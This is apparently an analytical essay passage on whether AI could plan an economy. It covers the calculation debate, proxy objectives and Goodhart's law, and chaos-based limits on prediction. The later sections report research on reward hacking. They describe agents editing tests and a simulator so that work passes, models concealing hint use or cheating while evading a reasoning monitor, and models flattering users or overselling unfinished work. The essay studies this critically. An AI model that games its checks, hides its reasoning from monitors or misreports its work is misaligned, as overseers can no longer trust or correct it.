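Shalizi objected in 2012 that this kind of method, which Cockshott had also used in a 1990 paper, solves a different problem. It assumes that the planners have already decided how much of everything people should get, and that there is only one way to make each product. Given an order for 50 jackets and 50 blankets, it would calculate that the workshop needs 100 lengths of cloth and 150 hours, but it wouldn't find that 50 of each is the best plan. Shalizi is right about this, but adding up the inputs is still useful if planners learn what people want from a consumer market, as Cockshott and Cottrell propose.

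The amount of interdependence a planner must allow for can change the answer even more. Cottrell later estimated that a computer far slower than today's best could distribute 80,000 goods among six billion people in about five minutes. In *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) replied that he had treated the value of each good as independent of the others. A baseball bat, for example, is worth more to someone who has a ball. They let every good affect the value of every other, raised the number of goods to the 373 million on sale at Amazon, and calculated that the fastest supercomputer would need 108,529 years.

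That figure depends on the assumption that any two products might interact. If each one interacted with only 100 others, the same arithmetic would give about 11 days. But the planner would need to know which 100 those were for each product, and a faster computer can't supply that information.

Fixed costs are a harder mathematical obstacle. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and no airline can run half a flight. Problems like this are non-convex, meaning that a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable. With 50 possible flights, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Shalizi notes that no efficient method works for all such problems. Airlines still schedule flights because they can use a good timetable without finding the best possible one.

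Fixed costs are a problem for markets too. The theorems on the efficiency of competitive markets exclude fixed costs, which in practice tend to produce monopolies. Cockshott and Cottrell similarly argue that if economists' ideal equilibrium is too hard for a computer to find, it is also too hard for millions of traders. Shalizi cites Robert Axtell's finding that traders who bargain in pairs can get close to an equilibrium in time proportional to *n*², much faster than known central methods. However, the outcome depends on who happens to trade with whom, and the process is a market rather than a plan.

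*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) goes further and proves that a version of the planning problem is undecidable. No single method can determine, for every economy its axioms allow and every policy objective, whether some allocation achieves the objective. As with Moore's particle, this doesn't rule out a good plan for a particular economy next year.

The first objection is about scale, and faster computers and better algorithms steadily weaken it. Shalizi himself says that planning works when the problem is limited enough, and that more computing power raises the limit.

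### A planner with unlimited computing

In *Max*, Parson (2020) sets aside the first objection by imagining an AI planner, Max, that can instantly optimise any well-specified objective. Max still needs accurate data, and people may have reasons to withhold them. Suppose the workshop's manager reports 120 hours of sewing time instead of 150, to get an easier target. Max then orders 20 jackets and 80 blankets, which is the best plan for the reported figures but yields 220 points instead of 250. Parson concludes that a planner that sets quantities would face this problem however good its computers were, while one that sets prices might not.

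Even honest people may be unable to tell a planner everything useful they know. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that if one mind had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But the information is scattered among people who each know a little about their own circumstances. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers have empty space this week. Hayek thought statistics couldn't give a central planner this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in place, quality and other details that matter to the decision.

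Hayek thought prices solved the problem by giving people only the information they needed. If a fire destroys 30 of the workshop's 100 lengths of cloth, the shadow price of cloth rises from 1 to 3 points and that of sewing time falls to zero. A blanket would now cost 3 points to make and be worth 2, so the workshop should make only jackets. The manager can work this out from the new prices without hearing about the fire.

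Cockshott and Cottrell reply that the manager needs to know more than the price of cloth. Selling the blanket-making equipment would be foolish if new cloth will arrive next week, but might be sensible if the cloth supplier has closed for good, and the price is the same in both cases. They also point out that a supermarket changes its orders much more often than its prices, so businesses already coordinate through quantities as well as prices.

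### Which knowledge computers can collect

Some of Hayek's examples are out of date. Airlines have kept central records of empty seats since the 1970s, and Cockshott and Cottrell note that nobody knows all the parts of an Airbus A340, because the list exists only in a database. The problem of dispersed information is also separate from the question of who does the computing. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction, where only the bidders know what the item is worth to them but a single auctioneer works out who wins. Local facts are no longer much of an obstacle to planning if people can record them and have a reason to report them truthfully.

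Skills and hunches that people can't easily describe are harder to collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI increasingly extracts this tacit knowledge from transcripts and records of how experts work. They model a headquarters and two local managers. Suppose a manager's extra effort is worth λ times as much when headquarters directs both branches together, and managers could realise a share α of that effort's single-branch value without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, for example, this condition is met when joint direction makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

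If managers can't pass on what they know, the model implies the opposite, that they should own their branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make such knowledge transferable and so to favour bigger, more centralised firms. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. A restaurant owner with a capable AI system could do the forecasting and stock control that used to require a chain's head office. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. Whether AI favours centralisation probably depends on who gets access to the AI and the data, which the model doesn't determine.

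Other knowledge doesn't exist yet when the planner asks for it. Nobody knows how many people would buy a new kind of jacket until someone offers it for sale. Acemoglu (2023) argues in Project Syndicate that Hayek was concerned with the creation of information as much as its use, so even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with the true nature of dispersed knowledge. Kiesling likewise says that economic calculation means discovering what things are worth in context, rather than processing data about them.

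Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, concludes that central planning is impossible no matter what AI the planners have, because only entrepreneurs set themselves new goals. That seems too strong, because a salaried designer, whose goal comes from an employer, can still invent something that no customer had asked for, and an AI system might do the same. A planner could also pay for thousands of trials, but these would take time and resources. The planner would also have to let people try ideas that its model rates as bad, and the planning would become less central the more it allowed this.

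### Unpredictable people and predictable bread

Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, holds that the disputes over planning and over what AI can predict are in important respects "the same thing". AI couldn't have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because that depended on too many factors and social interactions, and nobody had adequate data on them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he also cites the Fragile Families Challenge, but concedes that a powerful AI system with enough data might give accurate probability ranges.

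These examples are weaker evidence about planning than about prediction. If each of a million people independently has a 30 per cent chance of buying a loaf today, sales will typically be within about 500 loaves of 300,000, so a bread planner doesn't need to know who will buy one. The music industry could also respond to Swift's career without any record company having to predict it in 2005. Many singers tried, and companies printed more of the records that sold. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to try many things and react quickly. Markets often do this well, but other institutions can do it too.

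Hayek answered the point about bread by writing that totals look steady largely because people keep making adjustments, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. A planner who saw the steady totals and removed the people making those adjustments would repeat the mistake that Lucas criticised in economic models.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* criticizes Sunstein for accepting only half of Hayek's argument. The institute reads Hayek as saying that people produce the knowledge markets use by dealing with uncertainty and living with the consequences. If markets only gathered existing knowledge, an AI system that gathered it better could replace them. This is a stronger objection to planning than a shortage of data, because more sensors would reduce the shortage but wouldn't create the experience that produces the knowledge.

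### How far large firms plan

Large-scale planning is common inside companies. Herbert Simon, in a passage that Shalizi quotes, imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed organisations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, in America as well as in the Soviet Union, because most people work in organisations where bosses and departments coordinate the work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Walmart analyses its shops' sales records centrally and can know more about local stocks and customers than a shopkeeper once did.

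This shows that one organisation can collect and use an enormous amount of local information. But a firm has help that a planner of the whole economy would lack. It buys materials at prices it didn't have to compute. Hayek observed that even a big, highly mechanised plant relies on the market for roof tiles and stationery. A firm can also compare its costs with its revenue, and if it plans badly, customers can go to a rival. Firms are therefore good evidence against the claim that planning fails beyond a small scale, but weak evidence that one plan could replace all the markets around them.

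A direct comparison would be better, but so far there are mostly simulations. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) ran a planner and two kinds of market in the same artificial economies. The planner's welfare loss averaged 0.10 in the first ten, compared with 0.31 for the simpler market and 0.27 for the better one. Fernández Salguero warns against reading much into this. The planner, unlike the market firms, could use the table of which industries supply which, and about 41 per cent of industries in a typical run had no firm. The simulation also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

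### No agreed objective

Suppose the planner gets every fact about the workshop right but values a blanket at 4 points instead of 2. The best plan is now 100 blankets and no jackets. The facts about cloth and sewing time don't show which value is correct.

Kantorovich avoided the question by having the planners fix the proportions, such as one jacket per blanket, and then make as many sets as possible. Shalizi points out that someone still has to choose the proportions. No one has real preferences about 12 billion combinations of product and place. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in the details, and those details are also choices about values. Telling the planner to maximise the whole economy's profit doesn't help either, because the planner sets the prices that determine the profit.

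McAllester takes the values from what consumers pay, so people vote with their purchases. This makes the objective measurable and keeps it up to date. But people with more money get more votes. If a rich man would pay $50 for his third coat and a poor man can pay only $10 for his first, the rich man's coat counts five times as much. McAllester acknowledges this and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. Shalizi makes the same criticism of existing markets, which he says embody a choice of values just as a planner's objective does.

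Prices also leave out effects on people who aren't part of the sale. Parson favours keeping the market and having Max add a tax or subsidy to each price. If dyeing a jacket does $5 of damage to a river, Max adds a $5 tax, and buyers and sellers decide the rest. This needs far less information than planning every jacket, and it leaves people free to try new things. But someone still has to decide how much the damage is worth, and unlimited computing doesn't settle whose judgement Max should use.

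Acemoglu worries mainly about who would control the objective. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine was not caused by a failure to compute the right allocation.

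## What a strong optimiser does with an incomplete objective

Stalin chose a cruel objective, but a well-meant objective can also do harm if it leaves something out. Schmachtenberger argued in 2023 on the podcast The Great Simplification that an AI system told to raise GDP could do so through war and addiction. Adding inequality and carbon emissions to the objective would prevent some of this harm, but there would still be "lots of life that matters outside of those 10 metrics or 100 metrics", and the system could damage it to improve the score.

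He thinks this often happens without bad intentions. For example, the budget of an organisation that fights world hunger may depend on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides raise that number, but they can harm the soil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. Managers who use less of them to protect the soil may lose their funding. In his view, the damage grows with the ability to achieve goals, so a very capable AI system would make it much worse.

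Every list of metrics almost certainly leaves something out. It is less obvious whether a powerful optimiser would badly damage what is missing, but several mathematical models give conditions under which it would.

### How a useful measure stops working

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers relied on them for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

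David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which this happens. Suppose a health insurer uses step counts as a measure of health and rewards the customers with the highest counts. Some of them will have had an unusually active week and be no healthier than average. Others will walk so much that they injure themselves, since the link between steps and health that holds between 2,000 and 10,000 steps need not hold at 60,000. If people walk a lot mainly because they are already healthy, paying them to walk more may do little for their health. And somebody will cheat, for example by attaching the step counter to a dog.

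A proxy that has tracked what people value so far can still fail once someone maximises it, just as a good fit to past data is weak evidence of what an untried intervention will do. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make things worse. The result depends on the measure, the available choices and the surroundings.

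### Four attributes and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better but uses up more of a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum level. The optimiser keeps changing the world to increase a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

By their first theorem, if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the resource this frees to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the score, so the state couldn't have been final.

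Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20.

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the service starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6. The total is 16, and the squares add up to 80. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. If the optimiser treats the two rewarded attributes alike, and also the two omitted ones, it might pass through these states:

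| State | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resource left | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible total | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the original total | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the service improves. Anyone who compared the score with the total value up to the third state would find that both rose together. After that, every gain in the score lowers the total.

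The exchange also gets steadily worse. Raising an attribute by a small amount uses resource in proportion to the attribute's current size. When all four attributes are at 5, the optimiser gives up one unit of an omitted attribute for each unit it gains. When the scored attributes are at 7 and the omitted ones at 1, it gives up seven. The last step in the table adds about 0.14 to the score and takes a combined 2 from diversity and well-being. Losing a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score is therefore a sign of over-optimisation, but only someone who tracks the omitted attributes will see it.

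### When more metrics help

If the designers also reward diversity, the optimiser ends with three attributes at 5.8 and well-being at zero. The total is 17.3, above the starting value of 16. In this example the final total is 10 times the square root of the number of rewarded attributes, so each added metric raises the total, even though the optimiser still reduces any unrewarded attribute to zero.

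By the same arithmetic, if people cared equally about 100 attributes, an objective that included 10 of them would deliver 32 per cent of the best possible total, 50 would deliver 71 per cent, and 99 would deliver 99.5 per cent. Someone with values like these could reasonably dismiss Schmachtenberger's worry once the objective included enough of the attributes.

But this depends on adding the attributes up. Suppose the value of the recommendation service is the product of the four attributes instead. It starts at 2 × 2 × 6 × 6 = 144 and could reach 5⁴ = 625. If the designers omit one attribute, the optimiser takes it to zero, and the product becomes zero too. An objective that includes 99 of 100 attributes would be as bad as one that includes only one.

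Human values probably lie between these cases. People can trade some things against each other, such as a shorter commute against a bigger flat, but no amount of free time makes up for having no air to breathe. On The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger gave an example from nutrition of something that can't be traded. A person can't get magnesium from calcium, however much calcium they eat, so a diet with plenty of calories may still leave them malnourished. His argument is strongest for omitted attributes that nothing else can replace.

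### How far an omitted attribute can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that optimising any proxy of this kind eventually pushes total value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of value, moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (Mathematically, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that value is compact.) Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

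An example from the philosopher Sven Neth shows how much the floor matters. Two attributes, *x* and *y*, must satisfy

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20,

and their total value is *x* + *y*. The best state has both at about 3.3, for a total of 6.6. Suppose the objective mentions only *x*. If *y* can't fall below zero, the optimiser ends with *x* at 4.25 and *y* at 0, so the total is 4.25. If we lower the floor to −10, *x* ends at 4.32 and the total is −5.7. With a floor of −100, *x* is still 4.32 and the total is −95.7. Lowering *y* by 100 raises *x* by only 0.07, but an optimiser that values only *x* will still do it.

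Some trade-offs never turn bad. In another of Neth's examples, *x* + *y* can be at most 5, and people value *y* twice as much as *x*. If the objective mentions only *y*, the optimiser gains one unit of *y* for each unit of *x* it gives up, so people always benefit from the exchange. If the objective mentions only *x*, people lose from every exchange of *y* for *x*. Trade-offs that are worthwhile at first can turn bad later if people value extra units of something less as they get more of it, or if each extra unit requires giving up more of something else.

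### Neth's criticism of the condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't show that optimisation makes anything worse. In the first example with *x* and *y*, suppose both start at 2 and neither can fall below zero. The condition holds, but optimising *x* raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The theorem guarantees a terrible result only if the floor is low enough, which it might not be.

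The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a measure that ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The condition no longer holds, because value cannot fall below 0 and so harm cannot be unlimited. But the optimiser still ends in the same bad corner, so the harm can still be serious.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state with the highest possible value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. The optimiser drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so under this condition it can't end in one of the best states. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, the optimiser eventually leaves people worse off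 than if it had done nothing.

In the recommendation service, Minimal Balance holds whether value is a sum or a product, because all four attributes are at 5 in the best state. Actual Balance holds for the product, since one attribute at zero makes the product zero. It fails for the sum, because a state with one attribute at zero can still total 17.3, more than the original 16. Yet rewarding two attributes lowered the total to 14.1, so optimisation can make things worse even where Actual Balance fails. A modeller who omits several attributes should therefore also compare the current state with the best state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors.

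Neth also defines the loss from using a proxy, which helps designers decide whether a better objective is worth the resources it takes. Rewarding two attributes leaves the final total 5.9 below the best possible 20, and rewarding three leaves it 2.7 below. For designers who now reward two, measuring a third attribute is therefore worth up to 3.2 units of value, and measuring all four is worth up to 5.9.

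This calculation requires some idea of what people really value, and people use proxies largely because their values are hard to measure. A rough judgement may still be enough, since the designers don't need a formula to ask whether more advertising revenue could make up for a community with no well-being left.

All of these results describe where a process ends. Neth points out that they don't establish how quickly it gets there, so they can't show whether a given system will do harm next month or only in the distant future.

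### When the optimiser needs what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimiser can lower any omitted attribute without making the rewarded ones harder to achieve. This is often false in an interdependent system.

Suppose a program manages a lake with 100 tons of fish and has to maximise the total catch. When the stock is at 50 tons, it grows by 12.5 tons a year. If the objective covers only this year, the program catches all 100 tons. If it covers 50 years, the program can catch 50 tons straight away and 12.5 tons in each later year, which adds up to over 600 tons. So it will keep a large breeding stock for decades, even though live fish aren't part of the objective.

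But this protection is limited. The program will catch the remaining fish in the last year, because nothing after that counts. The objective also doesn't reward keeping more fish than the catch requires, so birds that need a stock of 70 tons will go hungry. And if the objective is tons of protein instead of fish, the program may drain the lake once a factory can make protein more cheaply.

Interdependence can therefore make an incomplete objective safer than the theorem suggests, provided that the score depends on the omitted attribute for the whole period that people care about. A modeller can check this by asking whether the score would drop if the omitted attribute fell to its floor. If so, the optimiser has a reason to keep the attribute above its floor, at least until it finds a substitute. Neth adds that events outside the optimiser's control might also stop it from driving everything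 to its floor, but thinks it unwise to count on this.

### Objectives that include everything

An objective can include every attribute but weight them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant. Its objective includes the number of meals and customer satisfaction, both of which its owners care about. With a fixed budget, it can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. If the objective puts too much weight on the number of meals, the system may give up satisfaction entirely.

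They proved a general result for bounded sets of possible states. For each state in which no attribute can be improved without making another worse, some objective that rewards all the attributes will lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser there. The worst result of wrong weights is therefore the worst of these states. For the recommendation service with added values, that state has one attribute at 10 and the others at zero. Its total of 10 is lower than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out two attributes.

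The weights have to be very wrong for this to happen. If the objective counts revenue twice as much as each of the other attributes, the optimiser ends with revenue at 7.6 and each of the others at 3.8. The total is 18.9, close to the best possible 20. If it counts revenue ten times as much, the total falls to 12.8. So including every attribute in the objective protects people fairly well against moderate errors in the weights, at least when total value is a sum.

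Rewarding people's means as if they were ends is a different and much more damaging kind of error. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied it in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods of learning people's goals from their choices don't distinguish these cases well.

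They built a world with three states, similar to planning a holiday, to show how much this matters. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing is worth −1 and a holiday is worth 100. Each holiday requires one day of packing and 100 ordinary days, so the average is 99/102, or about 1 per day. An assistant that sees someone pack before every holiday concludes that packing is worth 5. On that estimate, packing every day averages 5 per day, while going on holidays averages only 105/102. An assistant that maximises this objective makes its owner pack every day and never leave. The true average is then −1 per day, the worst possible.

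The error was small compared with the value of the holiday. They proved that in this three-state world, any given degree of confusion between means and ends produces the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait for another chance at it is long enough. The theorem doesn't cover other worlds, but the mechanism seems plausible wherever people can only occasionally reach their real goals and can repeat the preparations as often as they like.

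### Rare errors that a thorough search finds

Developers might try to catch a bad objective by testing how often it disagrees with human judgement. Cross and colleagues examined what such a test can guarantee. In their simplest example, an AI system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the setting valued at 0 makes two trains collide. A faulty objective agrees with people on the first three settings but gives the collision a value of 1. An optimiser that follows this objective will always choose the collision, even though the objective is right in three cases out of four.

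Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, and an objective could be wrong about only one of them. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen settings would have about a 1 per cent chance of including that setting, but an optimiser that compares all the settings will always find it. Cross and colleagues call an objective catastrophic if an optimiser of unlimited power pursuing it would bring about the outcome that people value least. They proved that if people regard no setting as perfect, a test can exclude every catastrophic objective only by allowing no errors.

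The requirement is looser when many outcomes would fully satisfy people. If they regard half of the settings as perfect, an objective on the same 0-to-1 scale must be wrong about more than half of all settings to be catastrophic in this sense. If it gives even one perfect setting the top value of 1, an optimiser might choose that setting.

When states vary continuously, an objective can pass any test that limits the share of states with a large error and still rank the worst state highest. Suppose an objective matches human values exactly, except for a narrow spike that gives the worst state the highest score. A narrow enough spike keeps that share below any limit the test sets.

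This proves that bad objectives can pass, but as Cross and colleagues make clear, it doesn't show how often they would. They describe the objective with the spike as not particularly natural and expect that, with a strong test, most natural objectives would be well aligned. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which may make isolated spikes at exactly the worst state uncommon. But spikes at other bad states can also do harm. If an objective overrates even a few bad states strongly enough, a thorough search will end at one of them, so an objective's average accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when someone maximises it.

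### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information an objective must contain to be safe. It considers objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that produce them. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety systems shut down parts of the grid, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. A developer who foresaw this could forbid it, but the agent might find another harmful way to score well.

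They measure catastrophe against two baselines. An AI system that knows nothing about the world usually does little harm, much as a robot with an untrained neural network just falls over. But a superintelligent system that pursued a randomly chosen objective might rearrange the whole world in a way that nobody wants. They call an objective's performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two levels. On a scale where 0 is worthless and 1 is ideal, they proved that a safe objective must contain at least

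(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))]

bits of information about what people want. Here *V* is the safety threshold, and *q* is roughly the value that a random objective would achieve. The attainability *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this chance is highest.

The expression in square brackets is roughly the number of bits needed to specify an acceptable outcome. If one outcome in 100 is safe, specifying a safe one with certainty takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. With a threshold of 0.5, about 2.3 bits are enough. But the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective also has to specify safe alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs about a million alternatives.

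With *p* = 10⁻⁶, *V* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, the minimum is therefore about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is far less than the text developers use to train a language model. This remains true if random objectives are much worse. If *q* is one in a trillion, the minimum rises to about 19 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the number of bits could be much larger, because specifying one outcome for the coding agent, including all future logs and requests, might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. For the minimum to reach a million terabytes with the other values unchanged, *p* would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. A value that small isn't absurd for an outcome described down to the last log entry. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than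 the number needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, 40 bits are enough, however long its description.

They could reply that nearly all terabyte-long records are meaningless noise, so safe outcomes might be vastly rarer than one in a trillion. But a short rule could exclude most of the noise. This points to the theorem's most doubtful assumption, that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, someone who knew that a blackout with 1,000 deaths was terrible would have no idea whether one with 1,001 deaths was good or bad. Real values have patterns, and a designer can use them to describe huge numbers of outcomes at once.

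Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping would help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they always are, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

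I don't find this convincing for large groups. "The grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" covers an enormous number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If *p* for that group is 0.5, the minimum drops to less than 5 bits. Meeting that minimum wouldn't make the objective safe, because the designer would still have to define "hurt" in a way that the agent couldn't exploit.

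So the theorem supports the alarming conclusion only if safe outcomes have very little in common that a designer could describe. The theorem assumes this is true of human values, but to what extent is an open question. The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective once, before the agent learns about the world.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy objective, so researchers can measure what happens when a chatbot is optimised too strongly for it.

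Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for human preferences and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the imitations. As they pushed harder, the imitation's score kept rising, while the score from the stand-in for human preferences rose at first and later fell. When they generated many answers and picked the best-scoring one, the true gain was roughly

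*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the choice has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at *d* = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Neth cites these curves as a more realistic case of the pattern in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

That experiment used very old models, from the GPT-3 generation. Researchers have since studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the objective. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the objective rewarded that answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but rarely mentioned it in their written reasoning.

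Another 2025 experiment, by Bowen Baker and colleagues, tested what happens when developers add a metric. They trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning and flagged cheating. When they added a penalty for flagged reasoning to the objective, the model eventually learned to cheat without writing down that it intended to. Optimisation had made the model's reasoning a worse sign of what it was doing. This supports Schmachtenberger's doubt that adding metrics solves the problem, at least when the added metric is easy to game.

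Marklund and colleagues also point to recent reports of AI agents changing the tests for their own code to get better results. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini designed the ImpossibleBench benchmark to measure how readily models exploit tests. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so a model that passes them must have broken those instructions. This avoids a common problem in measuring reward hacking, where a high score usually looks the same whether the model earned it or cheated.

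Objectives based on people's approval have a similar weakness. They measure whether an answer pleases the user, but not whether it is true. According to Neth, models trained on human feedback become flattering and deceptive because users like such answers.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the same kind of problem in everyday use. It reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check. This is one researcher's experience and gives no rate, but it is what we would expect if training rewards work that looks finished to a grader who can't easily see its flaws.

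These findings show that current models exploit gaps in their objectives, including gaps that developers have tried to close, but they are much weaker evidence that this leads to catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research did little harm, and that developers could usually fix the objective afterwards. The harm may have been small partly because the worst possible outcome was mild. A model that cheats on a programming exercise normally produces a useless program at worst, whereas the same behaviour in software that controls an electricity grid could cause a blackout.

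## Whether limits on prediction restrain a capable optimiser

An optimiser with a flawed objective may do less damage if the world is too unpredictable for its plans to work. Some writers conclude that unpredictability will restrain even a very intelligent AI system. That depends partly on whether the system fails to foresee the harm it does, or foresees it and gives it no weight.

### Ignorance and indifference

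In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill sparrows because sparrows eat grain. Sparrows also eat insects, and after people had killed enormous numbers of the birds, locusts and other insects multiplied and damaged the crops. In 1960 the government took sparrows off its list of pests. The planners wanted more grain, so with a better model of what sparrows eat, they would have had a reason not to start the campaign.

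DuPont used the chemical C8 to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 it had found C8 in the tap water of nearby communities, and it already had evidence from animal studies that the chemical could be harmful. It kept using C8 for more than two decades. The law professor Roy Shapira and the economist Luigi Zingales later argued that DuPont could expect to make more money by polluting, even though prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. Most of that damage fell on people outside the company, so predicting it more accurately would not have made prevention more profitable.

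Better predictions can make an optimiser more harmful if it is indifferent to the harm it causes. Suppose a clean process would earn a firm $100 million, while a dirty one would earn $103 million and do $50 million of damage to other people. The firm would choose the clean process if its model wrongly put the profit from the dirty one at $95 million, but would choose the dirty process if its model were perfect.

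### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even an AI system with unlimited memory and computing power could not do some tasks very well. The main reason is chaos. Better measurements would extend forecasts of a chaotic system, but quantum mechanics limits how precise a measurement can be.

Heninger (2023) illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks on a flat board. The disks have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart. If the ball arrives a small distance, *e* cm, to one side of its planned path, it hits the disk at a point where the surface is angled at least *e*/2 radians away from what was planned. The bounce doubles this error to at least *e* radians, so after crossing the 5 cm to the next disk, the ball is at least 5*e* cm off its path.

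After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm, so a ball aimed at the middle of a disk can miss it. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow about three bounces. Making it a million times more accurate, down to the size of an atom, would add fewer than nine more. Heninger concludes that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

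Heninger and Johnson think that limits on prediction may also protect people from manipulation. Individual neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain amplifies atomic events until they affect what a person does, but Heninger and Johnson consider it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligent system would struggle to gain precise, long-term control over someone.

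### Other reasons to expect a ceiling

In *Irreducible Detail*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that the world is full of detail that no simple, general theory can predict. The features of a species, for example, fit many other details of its ecosystem, so predicting them requires knowing those details. In finance, the ability to predict the returns of particular assets would be so valuable that few people can have it for long. Hanson expects intelligence to consist mostly of many specialised tools, so he doubts that a single discovery would let one small AI project overtake everyone else.

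The financial limit depends on what competitors know. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a start-up founder said his AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his system had taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest. This fits Hanson's argument, but the competition didn't prevent the initial gain. Hanson's conclusion is also about how quickly one project could pull ahead, and a system that accumulated its tools slowly could eventually be just as capable.

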